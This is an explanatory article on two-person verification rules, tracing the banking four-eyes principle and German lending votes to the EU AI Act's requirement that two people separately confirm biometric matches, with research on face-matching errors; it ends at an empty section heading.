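# Two-person verification rules for AI decisions, from banking four-eyes practice to the EU AI Act

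## How the four-eyes principle works in banks

A two-person verification rule requires at least two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it. Banks call this the four-eyes principle (in German, *Vier-Augen-Prinzip*) and use it for payments, loans and the make-up of their management. For software that identifies people by face or voice, the European Union's AI Act similarly requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Some expect the second person to catch what the first missed. Others expect each person to check less carefully because the other is checking too. A third view is that the rule helps mainly by identifying who is responsible for a decision and making misconduct riskier.

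### One payment, two approvals

Suppose a bank owes a software supplier €48,000. An employee in the accounts department, the "maker", opens the payment program under her own login and copies the supplier's account number, the amount and the due date from the invoice. When she presses "submit", the program puts the payment in a queue as pending instead of sending the money. A second employee, the "checker", opens the queue under his own login. He compares the entry with the invoice, checks that the account number matches the one the bank has on file for the supplier, and looks up whether anybody ordered the software. Then he either releases the payment or sends it back with a reason.

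If the maker tries to release the payment herself, the program blocks the release because the same login created the payment. BaFin, the German financial regulator, expects a barrier of this sort. Its minimum requirements for risk management, *MaRisk* (2026), require a bank that processes its business by computer to secure the separation of functions through suitable procedures and safeguards. The program only compares logins, so it cannot confirm that two people were involved or that the checker reviewed the payment. If a checker gives a colleague his password before going on holiday, the colleague can create and release a payment alone. The program will also let a checker release forty payments in two minutes, which is too fast to review them properly.

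Some banks add a third person. JD Supra's *Too Complex to Succeed* quotes a court's description of Citibank's "six-eye" procedure, in which a maker enters the payment, a checker reviews and verifies it, and an approver must give final consent before the money leaves.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's Core Principles, international standards for bank supervisors published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), include the four-eyes principle as one item on a longer list. They define it as segregation of duties, cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures, which are different controls. Segregation of duties splits a job so that nobody does all of it, as when one employee orders software and another pays for it. Cross-checking means that someone looks at work already done. Under dual control of assets, a vault, for example, opens only with two keys. A double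 signature is two names on a document, regardless of what the signatories did before signing. The payment to the software supplier combines segregation of duties with cross-checking. A bank could drop the cross-checking, keep the two signatures, and still say that it applies the four-eyes principle.

### Two people at the head of the bank

The term "four-eyes principle" also refers to a rule that a bank must have at least two managing directors, and much of the legal history concerns this rule. Germany adopted it in the second amendment to its Banking Act, which made it a condition for a banking licence. Krimphove (2015), in *Banken- und Wirtschaftskrisen als „Motor“ der Entwicklung des Bank- und Kapitalmarktrechts*, dates the amendment to 24 March 1976 and links it to the crisis at Herstatt, a bank whose risks had grown far too large for its capital.

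The European Community followed a year later. Article 3(2) of the *First Council Directive of 12 December 1977* (1977) required national authorities to license a bank only if at least two persons effectively directed its business, and to refuse the licence if those persons lacked good repute or sufficient experience. Member states could exempt existing banks that belonged permanently to a central body, provided that this body was liable for their debts, could instruct their managers, and was supervised together with them. Britain put the requirement into national law in the *Banking Act 1979* (1979), whose minimum criteria for a licensed institution include having two individuals who effectively direct the business.

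The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2000/12/EC* (2000) repeated the wording in Article 6(1), and a 2006 recast kept it. It is now in Article 13(1) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2013/36/EU* (2013), which allows authorities to license a bank only where "at least two persons effectively direct the business".

The rule that two people must direct a bank is old but has surprisingly little official explanation. In *Cases T-133/16 to T-136/16* (2018), four regional banks of the French group Crédit Agricole challenged the European Central Bank (ECB) in the General Court of the European Union. The ECB had refused to let any of them count its board chairman as one of its two directing persons. The judges found that no recital in any of the directives since 1977 gave the rule's purpose. They thought it could keep a bank under direction if one of the two could no longer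 do the job, and have the two monitor each other.

The banks argued in that case that if the chairman does not count, the second directing person will usually be a deputy chief executive, who answers to the chief executive, and that a subordinate is poorly placed to check a superior's decisions. The court accepted that the older directives could be read as letting the chairman count. It held that the 2013 directive could not, because it makes the non-executive board members responsible for overseeing the managers, and a chairman who helped run the bank would be overseeing himself. Both directing persons must therefore belong to senior management. The decision protects the board's independence from the managers but does not settle how freely a deputy can contradict the chief executive.

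British guidance gives more detail on what the two are supposed to do. *SYSC 4 General organisational requirements*, a chapter of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) handbook that covers a range of financial firms, refers to "at least two independent minds" in making and carrying out policy. Someone who decides only a few aspects of the business does not count as one of the two, even if those decisions are significant. Each must take part in every significant decision, and a single dominant figure raises doubts about whether the firm meets the requirement. Neither is expected to take part in the daily execution of policy.

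Having two people at the head of a bank therefore does not guarantee that two people have looked at any particular payment or loan. Austrian case law brings the rule somewhat closer to individual transactions. In OGH (2000), the Austrian Supreme Court held that the statutory *Vier-Augen-Prinzip* limits the authority of people who act for a bank, including branch managers. This limit affects whose signature can bind the bank to a customer, but it does not require the signatories to examine what they sign.

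### Two votes on a loan

Germany has a separate rule for lending, which applies to individual decisions. BaFin divides the lending business into a front office (*Markt*), which initiates loans, and a back office (*Marktfolge*), which does not sell. Depending on the loan's type, size, complexity and risk, both offices must vote to approve it. They must have separate lines of command up to the management board, and this also applies when a deputy stands in for an absent colleague. Where a committee decides, the bank must set the majorities so that the other members cannot outvote the back office.

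The back office must base its vote on at least a "material plausibility check". The employee need not repeat the front office's work, but must judge whether the decision is comprehensible and defensible, how much weight the front-office vote deserves, and whether the amount and form of the loan are justifiable. To do this, the employee must have access to all the essential loan documents. If the front office has calculated that a bakery can afford a loan of €2 million, the back office may check whether that calculation is consistent instead of making its own from the bakery's accounts. This check has a fair chance of revealing a visible flaw in the reasoning, but less chance of revealing a wrong figure that fits the reasoning.

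When the votes differ, the bank must either refuse the loan or pass the decision to a higher level of authority. However, a managing director with personal authority to grant loans can decide against the votes, in which case the bank must highlight the decision in its risk report.

Many loans never need a second vote. Each bank decides which of its lending is "risk-relevant", and BaFin expects standardised retail business to count as non-risk-relevant, which requires only one vote. One vote can also be enough for loans that a third party initiates, for instance when a customer's own bank passes on an application for a public development loan. Very small institutions may drop the two-vote requirement if their managing directors handle and decide the risk-relevant loans themselves. The earlier conditions for dropping the split between front and back office included a credit volume of no more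 than €100 million and a management of only two people, according to a commentary on Mondaq, a site for articles by law firms. The current test is broader and covers banks with a balance sheet below €1 billion on a four-year average, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BaFin's 9th revision of the MaRisk* (2026), though dropping the split must still be proportionate to the size and complexity of the lending.

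The same revision, in force since 30 June 2026, exempted the largest banks from the German rules because the ECB supervises them directly. According to Regulation Tomorrow, some of them will probably keep applying parts of the rules voluntarily. The regulators evidently think a second vote should be required only when a loan is risky enough, and they let the banks make most of the judgments about risk.

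### Mistakes and fraud call for different colleagues

A second approval can serve to catch honest mistakes or to prevent fraud. Texts on the four-eyes principle often combine these purposes. The FCA wants both directing persons to apply their judgment so that major errors become less likely, and it wants each to be able to detect and resist dishonesty in the other. The Basel standards include the principle among controls that should also prevent and detect fraud, embezzlement and unauthorised trading.

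The two aims call for different choices of second person. To catch mistakes, a bank wants someone who knows the work, has time for it and can see the original documents. The employee at the next desk is often ideal. She knows that a supplier normally bills about €5,000, so she questions an invoice for €48,000. But she must not share the maker's misunderstandings. If both learned the software from the same faulty manual, both will pass the same faulty entry. People can also share a mistake without such a manual. The Citibank payment required ticking three boxes in the software and entering an account number, but all three employees believed that one setting was enough. According to JD Supra, the reason never became clear. Two people's errors are independent when a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely, and having two logins doesn't make them independent.

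To guard against fraud, a bank wants the checker to have no close ties to the maker. An employee at the next desk may be the maker's friend, owe her a favour, or share in a bonus that depends on the deal. A stranger from another department can be the better safeguard, even if he understands the transaction only moderately well, because the maker would have to recruit him before she could steal anything.

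When a German bank lends to its own staff or directors, there is no ordinary front office to balance against the back office. BaFin therefore calls for the involvement of a suitable unit that takes no part in processing loans, such as the personnel department. A personnel officer contributes independence from the lending department rather than skill in checking loans. Similar thinking seems to be behind the rule that banks must rotate the experts who value property offered as security. Rotation sacrifices some familiarity with the local market but makes it harder to maintain an overly close relationship with one valuer.

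A second person who approves without reading fails at both tasks, because mistakes go through and a thief doesn't need an accomplice.

### In sequence or in parallel, together or apart

Two people can review a case in sequence or in parallel. Payment controls run in sequence because the checker has nothing to check until the maker has made an entry. German lending mostly works this way too, with the back office examining the front office's conclusions. In a parallel arrangement, both people receive the same file and neither waits for the other. For example, two credit analysts might each rate the bakery on a separate form. This takes about twice the labour, and a plausibility check avoids that extra work.

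The order of the checks does not determine how much the second person knows about the first person's opinion. In a sequential check, a payment program can hide the amount the maker typed, have the checker enter it again from the invoice, and compare the two figures. Two analysts working in parallel at neighbouring desks may know each other's ratings before either has written one down.

In separate verification, each person makes and records their own judgment. In blind verification, the second person also does not know what the first decided. The two votes on a German loan are separate, since each office casts its own and a split vote has consequences. They are not blind, because the back office must weigh the front office's vote. The AI Act requires separate verification of a biometric match but does not settle whether one person may see the other's answer.

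Another arrangement is joint discussion, in which two managing directors talk through a loan and reach one decision. Each can supply facts the other lacks, and the arrangement suits the running of a bank, since the British guidance calls for both people to be involved in every significant decision. But the file records only the joint decision, so a later reader cannot tell whether the second director would have reached it alone or gave way to the first.

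A rule that requires two approvals gives each person a veto, whatever order they decide in. The second person can overturn the first person's approval but not a refusal, and if they review in sequence, a refused case may never reach the second person. The rule therefore guards against wrong approvals but not wrong refusals, unless the bank sends disagreements to someone more senior.

### From payments to faces

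Remote biometric identification means finding out who someone is, without their active involvement, by comparing their face, voice, gait or a similar trait with a database. For example, the police might have a still from a station camera that shows a man walking off with a stolen suitcase. Software compares his face with a collection of photographs and returns Daniel Roth (an invented name) as a candidate match, meaning that he is possibly the man in the image. If the man is actually someone else who resembles Roth, this is a false match.

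A verifier is a person who must confirm or reject such a result before anyone acts on it. An officer makes a wrong confirmation by approving the match when the stranger is the thief, and the police may then go to an innocent man's home. Rejecting the match when Roth did take the suitcase is a wrong rejection, and the police lose a correct lead.

In the accounts department, one person made the entry and another checked it. When software matches a still to a database photograph, the software takes the maker's role and both officers are checkers, which is closer to Citibank's six eyes than to the ordinary four. The officers also have less evidence to work with. An employee who doubts an invoice can telephone the supplier, but the officers may have only the same two pictures and any information the software provides about the resemblance.

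Automation bias and social loafing can both weaken the officers' check. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, as when an officer sees a similarity score of 96 per cent next to Roth's photograph and approves the match without comparing the shape of the ears. Social loafing is putting less effort into a task when responsibility for it is shared, as when an officer looks at the pictures for only two seconds because a colleague has to sign as well. Automation bias can affect a verifier working alone, but social loafing takes at least two people, so adding a second verifier creates the conditions for it.

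## What the EU AI Act requires before acting on a biometric match

The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for "high-risk" uses, which include remote biometric identification. Article 14 requires human oversight of all high-risk systems, and its fifth paragraph adds a rule for biometric matches. Under the current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation may not act or decide on the basis of an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. National or EU law can lift the rule for the police and for migration, border and asylum authorities.

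### Who has to make the check happen

The Act divides this duty between the provider and the deployer, whose definitions appear in the annotated text of *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The provider develops a system, or has another company develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. If a software company sells a face-search program to a football club, the company is the provider and the club is the deployer.

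Article 14(5) sets a result that the system's oversight measures must ensure, rather than simply ordering the club to appoint two verifiers. Under Article 14(3), the provider can build a measure into the system where technically feasible, specify one for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

The company could build the check into the software, much like the bank's payment program, so that a match stays pending until two different logins have approved it. Only then could anyone print a report or send the name to the security staff. Or the company could write in its manual that two trained people must check every match. Either approach seems to satisfy Article 14(3), but the manual works only if the club follows it. Article 26 therefore requires deployers to use a high-risk system according to its instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

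A technical barrier has limits too. To compare the faces, the first verifier must see the candidate's photograph. If she recognises the man, she can telephone the stewards before her colleague opens the case, and the software will have no record of the call.

### What each phrase covers

The ban on any "action or decision" applies however minor the action is. It clearly covers an arrest or a stadium ban, and probably also covers giving a name to the police or asking a man to step aside and show his ticket. Read literally, it would even stop a verifier from checking whether the man had a ticket for that game, although this could expose a false match. To be workable, the ban has to be read as allowing such checks as part of verification, but the Act does not make this distinction.

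The ban applies only to action "on the basis of" the system's identification. If a steward saw a man throw a flare and knows his name, the club can act on her statement without verifiers. It is less clear whether the ban applies when the software supplies the name first and a steward then remembers seeing him. Her memory may be genuine, or the photograph may have prompted it.

The words "separately verified and confirmed" combine two tasks, checking the match (verifying) and approving it (confirming). Someone who clicks "approve" without comparing the pictures has confirmed the match but not verified it. The natural reading of "separately" is that each person must do their own check, so a conversation that ends in one joint answer is not enough. The word does not clearly require blind verification, because an officer who knows her colleague's opinion can still examine the pictures and form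 her own opinion.

"Natural persons" is the legal term for human beings, as opposed to companies and other organisations. A second face-recognition program therefore cannot serve as the second verifier, however accurate it is.

The Act sets no minimum hours of training and no test for "competence, training and authority". Competence and training affect whether a verifier can tell two similar faces apart and understand the software's output. Authority affects whether the verifier's refusal counts. A junior steward may be very good at comparing faces, but if the head of security routinely overrules her, she has little authority to reject a match he has approved. The French banks raised a similar concern in court about deputies who answer to their chief executive.

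Article 14(4) applies to human overseers of all high-risk systems. The provider must enable them to understand the system's capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The legislators relied on such measures for most high-risk systems, but for remote biometric identification they also required a second person to check the match, though that person may be prone to the same bias.

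### What the recital and the log add

EU laws begin with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the articles. Courts use them to interpret the law, but a recital cannot create or remove a duty on its own. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* bases the two-person rule on the significant consequences that an incorrect match can have for people. It also gives practical guidance on who may verify a match and how to record their work.

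The two people may come from one organisation or several. A small club could use its own security officer for the first check of a match and pay an outside firm for the second. The outside verifier would not have to contradict her own boss, though a firm that wants to keep the contract might still hesitate to reject many matches.

One of the two verifiers may be the system's operator, which makes the minimum requirement weaker than it appears. The operator has already chosen the still from the footage, perhaps brightened or cropped it, run the search and picked one face from the results. Unlike the other verifier, who sees the pictures fresh, she has probably formed an opinion about the match by then, and her verification may be just a click that records it.

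According to the recital, the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delays, and automatic entries in the system's log could be enough to record the separate verifications. Nobody has to write a report about each check, but a club still needs the second verifier on a busy evening.

Article 12 requires part of this record. For remote biometric identification, the log must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people involved in verifying the result. It does not have to include how long each person looked at the pictures, which features they compared, or whether one had seen the other's answer, so a log can meet the requirement even if both people checked the match hastily.

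### Which systems fall under the rule

The rule applies to systems in point 1(a) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) derive three conditions from the Act's definition of remote biometric identification. The system's purpose must be to identify people, it must do so without their active involvement, and it must compare their biometric data with data in a reference database. The examples below come from the draft.

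| Use of AI | Within point 1(a)? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching stadium footage for an offender after an incident | Yes | Visitors take no active part in the search |
| Finding public figures in a broadcaster's archive by face or voice | Yes | The search uses a reference database and needs no help from the people in the recordings |
| Identifying a suspected burglar from a camera on private property | Yes | Point 1(a) covers private as well as public places |
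| Checking faces at a stadium entrance against a list of banned visitors | No | Visitors step in front of the camera to get in |
| Unlocking a phone with the owner's face | No | The phone only confirms a claimed identity |
| Following a suspect across cameras by clothing and body outline | No | The software does not extract or match biometric features |
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | No | This is high-risk under point 5(b), which has no two-person rule |

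The two stadium examples could involve the same club, software and list of banned supporters. If the software identifies a supporter in Saturday's footage, two people must verify the match before the club acts on it. If the software wrongly matches him to a banned man at the entrance a week later, Article 14(5) does not apply and one steward may turn him away. The rule differs because he is actively involved in the check at the entrance, but his involvement does not make the match more reliable or a mistake less unpleasant for him.

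Active involvement requires more than knowing about the cameras. Metro passengers who walk up to a sensor to pay for a journey are actively involved, but those who have only been informed by a sign that the ceiling cameras recognise faces are not. At a public event with a fenced security area, the Commission counts visitors as actively involved if they know about the check beforehand and must stand in a marked zone facing a scanner. This applies even if the scanner compares them with a list of terrorism suspects, so a match with that list falls outside the two-person rule.

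The draft is less consistent about people in police custody. In one example, officers photograph an arrested suspect and search a database with the picture, and the Commission considers the suspect actively involved. Elsewhere the draft includes samples that police take in custody "with coercion" among the material for a remote search. A suspect whom officers force to face a camera does not seem actively involved, so the Commission needs to clarify this before the guidelines become final.

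One machine can perform both verification and identification. When an automated border gate compares a traveller's face with her passport photograph, it only verifies that the passport is hers. If it also compares her face with a criminal database, it is performing remote biometric identification. The border guard may then need two people to verify the database result, but none to verify the passport result.

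The rule also does not closely match how much harm a mistake could do. A broadcaster that uses software to find a former minister in old recordings falls within point 1(a), although a wrong caption is usually easy to correct. A bank whose software wrongly gives someone a poor credit score may deny her a mortgage, yet the AI Act does not require a second person to check the score. If two people review the loan, they do so because of banking rules such as Germany's two-vote requirement.

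The broadcaster may be able to use an exemption from the high-risk classification. A system listed in Annex III is exempt if it poses no significant risk, does not profile people and meets one of four conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task. Merely promising that a human will check the results does not change the classification. The provider itself assesses whether the exemption applies, documents the assessment and registers the system in an EU database. Market surveillance authorities can penalise providers who misclassify a system to avoid the rules.

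Classifying a biometric system as high-risk does not make a search with it lawful. A club still needs a legal basis under data protection law to collect images of its supporters' faces. If it has none, the database is unlawful, however carefully two people verify each match.

### A search after a match

Suppose someone throws a flare into a group of families at a football match. The club may lawfully keep a database of photographs to identify the thrower, and an operator searches it using a still from a stadium camera. The software returns ten faces, with a season-ticket holder ranked first at a similarity score of 91 per cent.

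The club may not ban the man or report him to the police as the thrower on the basis of this match until two people have separately verified it. The operator enlarges both pictures, compares them and records her approval. She can count as the first verifier because Recital 73 allows the person using the system to be one of the two. A colleague then opens the case under his own login, makes his own comparison and records his answer. The software logs both names. If he also approves the match, the club has met the requirement and may act.

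The Act does not specify whether the colleague sees the operator's approval and the score of 91 per cent when he opens the case or only after he has answered. Article 14(4) gives some support to each design. He may need the score and an explanation of it to interpret the output correctly, but hiding the score until he has answered is one way to counter automation bias. A provider that shows both from the start can argue that the verifications are still separate, since each person records a judgment. Hiding them does more than the wording clearly requires.

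If the colleague rejects the match because the man's ears look different, the club has only one confirmation and cannot act on the identification. The Act does not require the club to close the case, consult someone more senior or give the rejection any lasting effect. German banks, by contrast, must either reject a loan with a split vote or refer it to a higher level of authority.

If two verifiers disagree, the club might send the pictures to a third person. If she approves the match, two people have confirmed it and one has rejected it, which appears to satisfy the words "at least two". This makes wrong confirmations more likely. Suppose each verifier approves one false match in ten and their errors are independent. The first two will both approve 1 per cent of false matches. If a third person decides whenever they disagree, the share rises to 2.8 per cent. A club could even keep asking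 new people until two approved the match. Article 14(5) does not clearly forbid this, although the log would show it, because Article 12 covers everyone involved in the verification, including those who rejected the match.

### From the 2021 proposal to the final law

The Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published on 21 April 2021, already required at least two people to verify and confirm an identification before anyone acted on it. It did not require them to do so separately or set a standard for their competence, and it contained no exemption for the police.

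National governments changed this in the Council while negotiating a common position over several compromise drafts. That position, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), added the word "separately" and the exemption. It went to ministers for approval on 6 December 2022. The cover note does not discuss Article 14(5) specifically. It gives a general explanation that changes for law enforcement should allow an appropriate level of flexibility, subject to safeguards, and respect the confidentiality of sensitive operational data.

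The European Parliament's position of June 2023 instead kept the two-person rule without an exemption and required both people to have the necessary competence, training and authority. The final law of 2024 combines the changes from both institutions. A football club therefore faces a stricter rule than the Commission proposed, while a police force may be entirely exempt if its country's law allows this.

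### Start date, older systems and missing guidance

No deployer has to follow Article 14(5) yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The legislators cited delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

The high-risk rules generally apply to systems already on the market or in service before 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly from that date on. Under the AI Act alone, a club that installs a face-search program in 2026 and does not change its design could therefore still use it in 2035 with a single verifier. Much will depend on whether a new version of the recognition software counts as a significant design change.

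Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if a system's design has not changed. A police force with an older system may therefore have more than two and a half years after the general start date to introduce a second verifier. The exemption for the police still applies after the deadline, so some forces may never have to introduce one.

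Technical standards could fill some of the gaps in Article 14(5), for instance by specifying how software should present a match to the second verifier. A provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on providers' quality management, and were still developing the others.

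The Commission also does not appear to have adopted final guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems by early December 2026. It published a draft on 19 May and invited comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). The part on general principles, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), provides for further consultation with the AI Board, a body of national representatives, before adoption. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

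These guidelines explain which systems are high-risk and only briefly cover how to oversee them. In May the European Commission was still preparing separate guidelines on deployers' other obligations, including human oversight. The Digital Omnibus confirms that the Commission must issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which include the two-person rule and the logging duty. Meanwhile, a provider designing a verification screen must decide for itself whether the second person may see the first person's answer.

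### The exemption for police and border authorities

The two-person requirement does not apply to systems used for policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. Without such a law, a police force needs two verifiers, just as a football club does. The European Commission's short summary of Article 14 refers only to an exception for specific law enforcement or border control scenarios, so a reader could wrongly conclude that police searches are exempt automatically.

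Only EU or national law can waive the second check, so an officer on night duty cannot skip it because a case seems urgent. The rule may differ between member states. A private company can use the exemption only when it works on behalf of the authorities, because the Act's definition of law enforcement includes such work. A club that looks for a flare thrower on its own account is still a private deployer and cannot use the exemption.

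Article 14(5) does not define "disproportionate" or restrict the exemption to emergencies. A parliament could exempt only searches for missing children, or it might try to exempt every police search, and the Court of Justice would then have to decide whether this was still a judgment about proportionality. Article 14(5) also leaves unclear whether an exempting law must mention the two-person rule expressly or whether a general police law that permits quick identification could be enough.

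#### The case for exempting them

The most obvious argument against requiring a second person is speed. If an abducted girl appears on a station camera and her train leaves in six minutes, finding another trained officer could take longer than the police have. Wrongly rejecting a match is also harmful here, and it is more likely when either of two people can veto the match.

Staffing is another argument. A small border post may have only one trained officer at night, while a large airport may have enough staff but many more matches. If the airport's software produces 120 candidate matches in an eight-hour shift and each comparison takes three minutes, one person needs six hours to review them. Having a second person check all 120 doubles the work to twelve hours and takes up most of another officer's shift.

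Secrecy may also be a reason not to require a second verifier, because each additional person who learns a suspect's name in an undercover investigation could leak it. The Council of the European Union wanted the Act to protect sensitive operational data, and a small investigative team might not want to tell anyone else. But its members could still verify each other's matches, so this argument applies mainly to very small teams.

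#### The case against

The burden may be smaller than it looks, because a rejection by the first officer at the airport already prevents action, so the second needs to see only the approved matches. If the first officer approves 20 of the 120, the second needs one hour instead of six. The border post can send its pictures to a regional centre, since Recital 73 allows the verifiers to belong to different organisations, and the automatic log removes most of the paperwork. But if only approved matches reach the second officer, he knows his colleague's decision before he looks at the faces. A deployer that wants blind verification must also send him some of the rejected matches, which adds back some of the work.

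A more serious objection is that the exemption can remove the check where a mistake does most harm. The lawmakers justified the two-person rule by the consequences of an incorrect match. A club that confuses a supporter with a flare thrower may take away his season ticket, but police who confuse a man with an armed robber may detain him. A false match could also damage an asylum seeker's case. Yet private deployers such as the club must still have two people verify a match, while the public authorities may need only one.

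Urgency justifies the exemption better in some of these cases than in others. When police look for an abducted child, acting on a false match may mean that an officer briefly speaks to the wrong family, which is a small harm compared with letting the abducted child leave on the train. When police use a match from last month's footage to prepare an arrest, a second comparison takes a few minutes, and they usually have time for it. A law that distinguished between these actions would be easier to defend than one that exempted the police as a whole.

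#### What remains if a country uses the exemption

The exemption lifts only the requirement that two people separately verify a match. The rest of Article 14 still applies, so the people overseeing the system must understand its limitations and be able to reject its output. Article 26(10) also forbids police from making a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the output of a search after the event. The European Commission suggests checking whether the person was somewhere else at the time as an example of further analysis. This could expose a false match that two people looking at the same pictures would both miss, but the Act does not require a second person to do it.

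The Act bans police from running live biometric searches in public places, except to find certain missing persons and victims, to prevent serious threats such as terrorist attacks, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Police generally need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority, and may not base an adverse decision solely on the system's output. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* connects this last restriction with Article 14 and concludes that two people must verify a match before the police act. This is correct as a general rule but omits the exemption from two-person verification, which does not exclude live searches.

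A judge has a smaller role in searches of recorded footage. The police must request authorisation for a targeted search for a known suspect no later than 48 hours after it begins. They do not need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect from facts directly linked to an offence. If the police, rather than the club, compared the flare thrower's face with their files, this would normally be an initial identification. They could run the search without a judge's approval, and it could turn a person with no known connection to the incident into a suspect. If national law also removed the second verifier, one officer might be the only person to check the match before the police began to investigate that person.

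The police must still document each use in the case file and send annual reports, without sensitive operational details, to the market surveillance and data protection authorities. These records can help someone find a mistake later, but they do not stop an officer from acting on it. Member states may adopt stricter rules for searches of recorded footage. A country can therefore keep the second verifier for its police, and could also require that person to work without knowing the first verifier's answer.

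## The case that a second verifier catches errors

The simplest argument for a two-person verification rule is that people make different mistakes. One officer might confirm a false face match because both men have a broad nose and heavy eyebrows. Her colleague might look at the ears first, notice that the lobes differ and reject it. He only has to be right about some of the pictures she gets wrong, even if he is no better at the task overall.

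People seem to make chance mistakes when comparing strangers' faces. Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, showed 113 online participants in the United States the same 80 pairs of photographs three times in one session and asked whether each pair showed one person or two. On average, participants got 81.8 per cent of the pairs right in the first round and 81.0 per cent in the second, but only 71.2 per cent right in both. About one answer in ten therefore went from right to wrong, although the pictures were the same. Some of these mistakes must be due to chance, and a second person is unlikely to make the same chance mistake on the same pair.

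### What two independent checks prevent and what they cost

Suppose each verifier wrongly confirms 20 per cent of false matches, and their errors are independent. Of 100 false matches, the first verifier confirms 20, and the second confirms four of those 20. The second verifier therefore catches four-fifths of the first one's wrong confirmations.

The 20 per cent is an invented figure, but real error rates can be similar. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports that passport officers accepted 14 per cent of fraudulent photographs when comparing them with people standing in front of them. If two such officers made independent errors, both would accept about 2 per cent of them.

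Requiring both verifiers to agree also increases the number of correct matches rejected. If each verifier wrongly rejects 10 per cent of correct matches, and their errors are independent, both confirm only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of them. The other 19 per cent are rejected, almost twice as many as with one verifier.

Whether the second verifier reduces total errors depends on how many of the candidate matches are false. The table applies the same error rates to 1,000 candidates.

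| False matches among 1,000 candidates | Verifiers | Wrong confirmations | Wrong rejections | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | One | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| 500 | Two | 20 | 95 | 115 |
| 100 | One | 20 | 90 | 110 |
| 100 | Two | 4 | 171 | 175 |

With these error rates, a second verifier reduces the total number of errors only if more than 36 per cent of the candidates are false. When one in ten is false, the rule prevents 16 wrong confirmations but loses another 81 correct matches, about five for each mistake it prevents. A football club might accept this because banning an innocent supporter is much worse than failing to identify a flare thrower, but police looking for an abducted child might not.

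Raw search results usually contain many false matches. If a search for one flare thrower returns ten different people, at least nine are wrong. But if the operator passes on only the most similar face, a much smaller share of the cases that reach the second verifier could be false matches.

### Combining ratings that people made alone

In most research on combined face judgments, participants rate pairs of photographs alone and researchers combine their answers afterwards, rather than requiring two people to approve a match. *Crowd effects in unfamiliar face matching* (White, Burton and colleagues, 2013) used yes-or-no answers from 300 people to 168 pairs of photographs, half of which showed the same person twice. Individuals were right 89.9 per cent of the time. The researchers formed random groups on a computer and took a majority vote for each pair. Groups of four did better than individuals,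 and groups of 64 were right 99.5 per cent of the time.

Groups of two did worse than individuals. When the two members disagreed, the researchers counted the tie as "same person", so one person's wrong confirmation was enough to make the group wrong. Under the AI Act, a disagreement means the match is not confirmed, so this result is not evidence against the two-person rule.

Carragher and Hancock argue that two yes-or-no answers cannot improve on one person's overall accuracy, because the second adds nothing if they agree and there is no majority if they differ. A two-person rule treats every disagreement as a rejection, so it can prevent many wrong confirmations even when overall accuracy stays the same or falls, as in the table above.

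Ratings contain more information than yes-or-no answers because they show how sure each person is. If one person thinks two faces are slightly more likely to match than not, and another is certain they differ, their average rating falls on the "different" side. White and colleagues had 30 students in Glasgow rate the similarity of each pair of faces from 1 to 7. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Individuals had a mean AUC of 0.907, and averaging two people's ratings raised it to 0.949.

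On a harder test with 62 online participants, averaging two ratings raised the AUC from 0.696 to 0.769, and averaging eight raised it to 0.860. Adding people beyond about ten brought little further improvement. White and colleagues explain that some photographs of different people look more alike to most viewers than some photographs of the same person. Adding verifiers does not help with these photographs because nearly everyone makes the same mistake.

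In another experiment, changing the question helped more than adding a second person. Thirty participants rated how similar two pictures were, and 30 others rated how likely the pictures were to show the same person. The first group's AUC was 0.724 individually and 0.778 in pairs, while individuals in the second group reached 0.809. A provider designing a verification screen could make this change at almost no cost.

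In Carragher and Hancock's experiment, averaging the ratings of two people raised accuracy from 81.8 to 84.9 per cent, and averaging three raised it to 88.5 per cent. Averaging one person's own first two ratings gave only 82.8 per cent. This suggests that a second person helps more than a second look by the same person.

However, most of the improvement came from recognising that two photographs showed the same person. Individuals wrongly accepted 21.3 per cent of the different-person pairs in the first round, and averaging two people's ratings reduced this only to 20.0 per cent. One reason is that participants became more inclined to answer "same" as the session went on. By the third round, individuals accepted 30.5 per cent of these pairs. When another 83 people did the rounds about a week apart, this drift was weaker, and averaging two ratings reduced wrong acceptances from 22.7 to 18.5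 per cent.

Even this falls far short of the calculated drop from 20 to 4 per cent. When ratings are averaged, one person's confident "same" can outweigh another's hesitant "different", but under a two-person rule the hesitant person can veto the match. Averaging experiments therefore show that two people together know more than one, but give little evidence of how many wrong confirmations a veto would prevent.

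### Applying the veto to examiners' ratings

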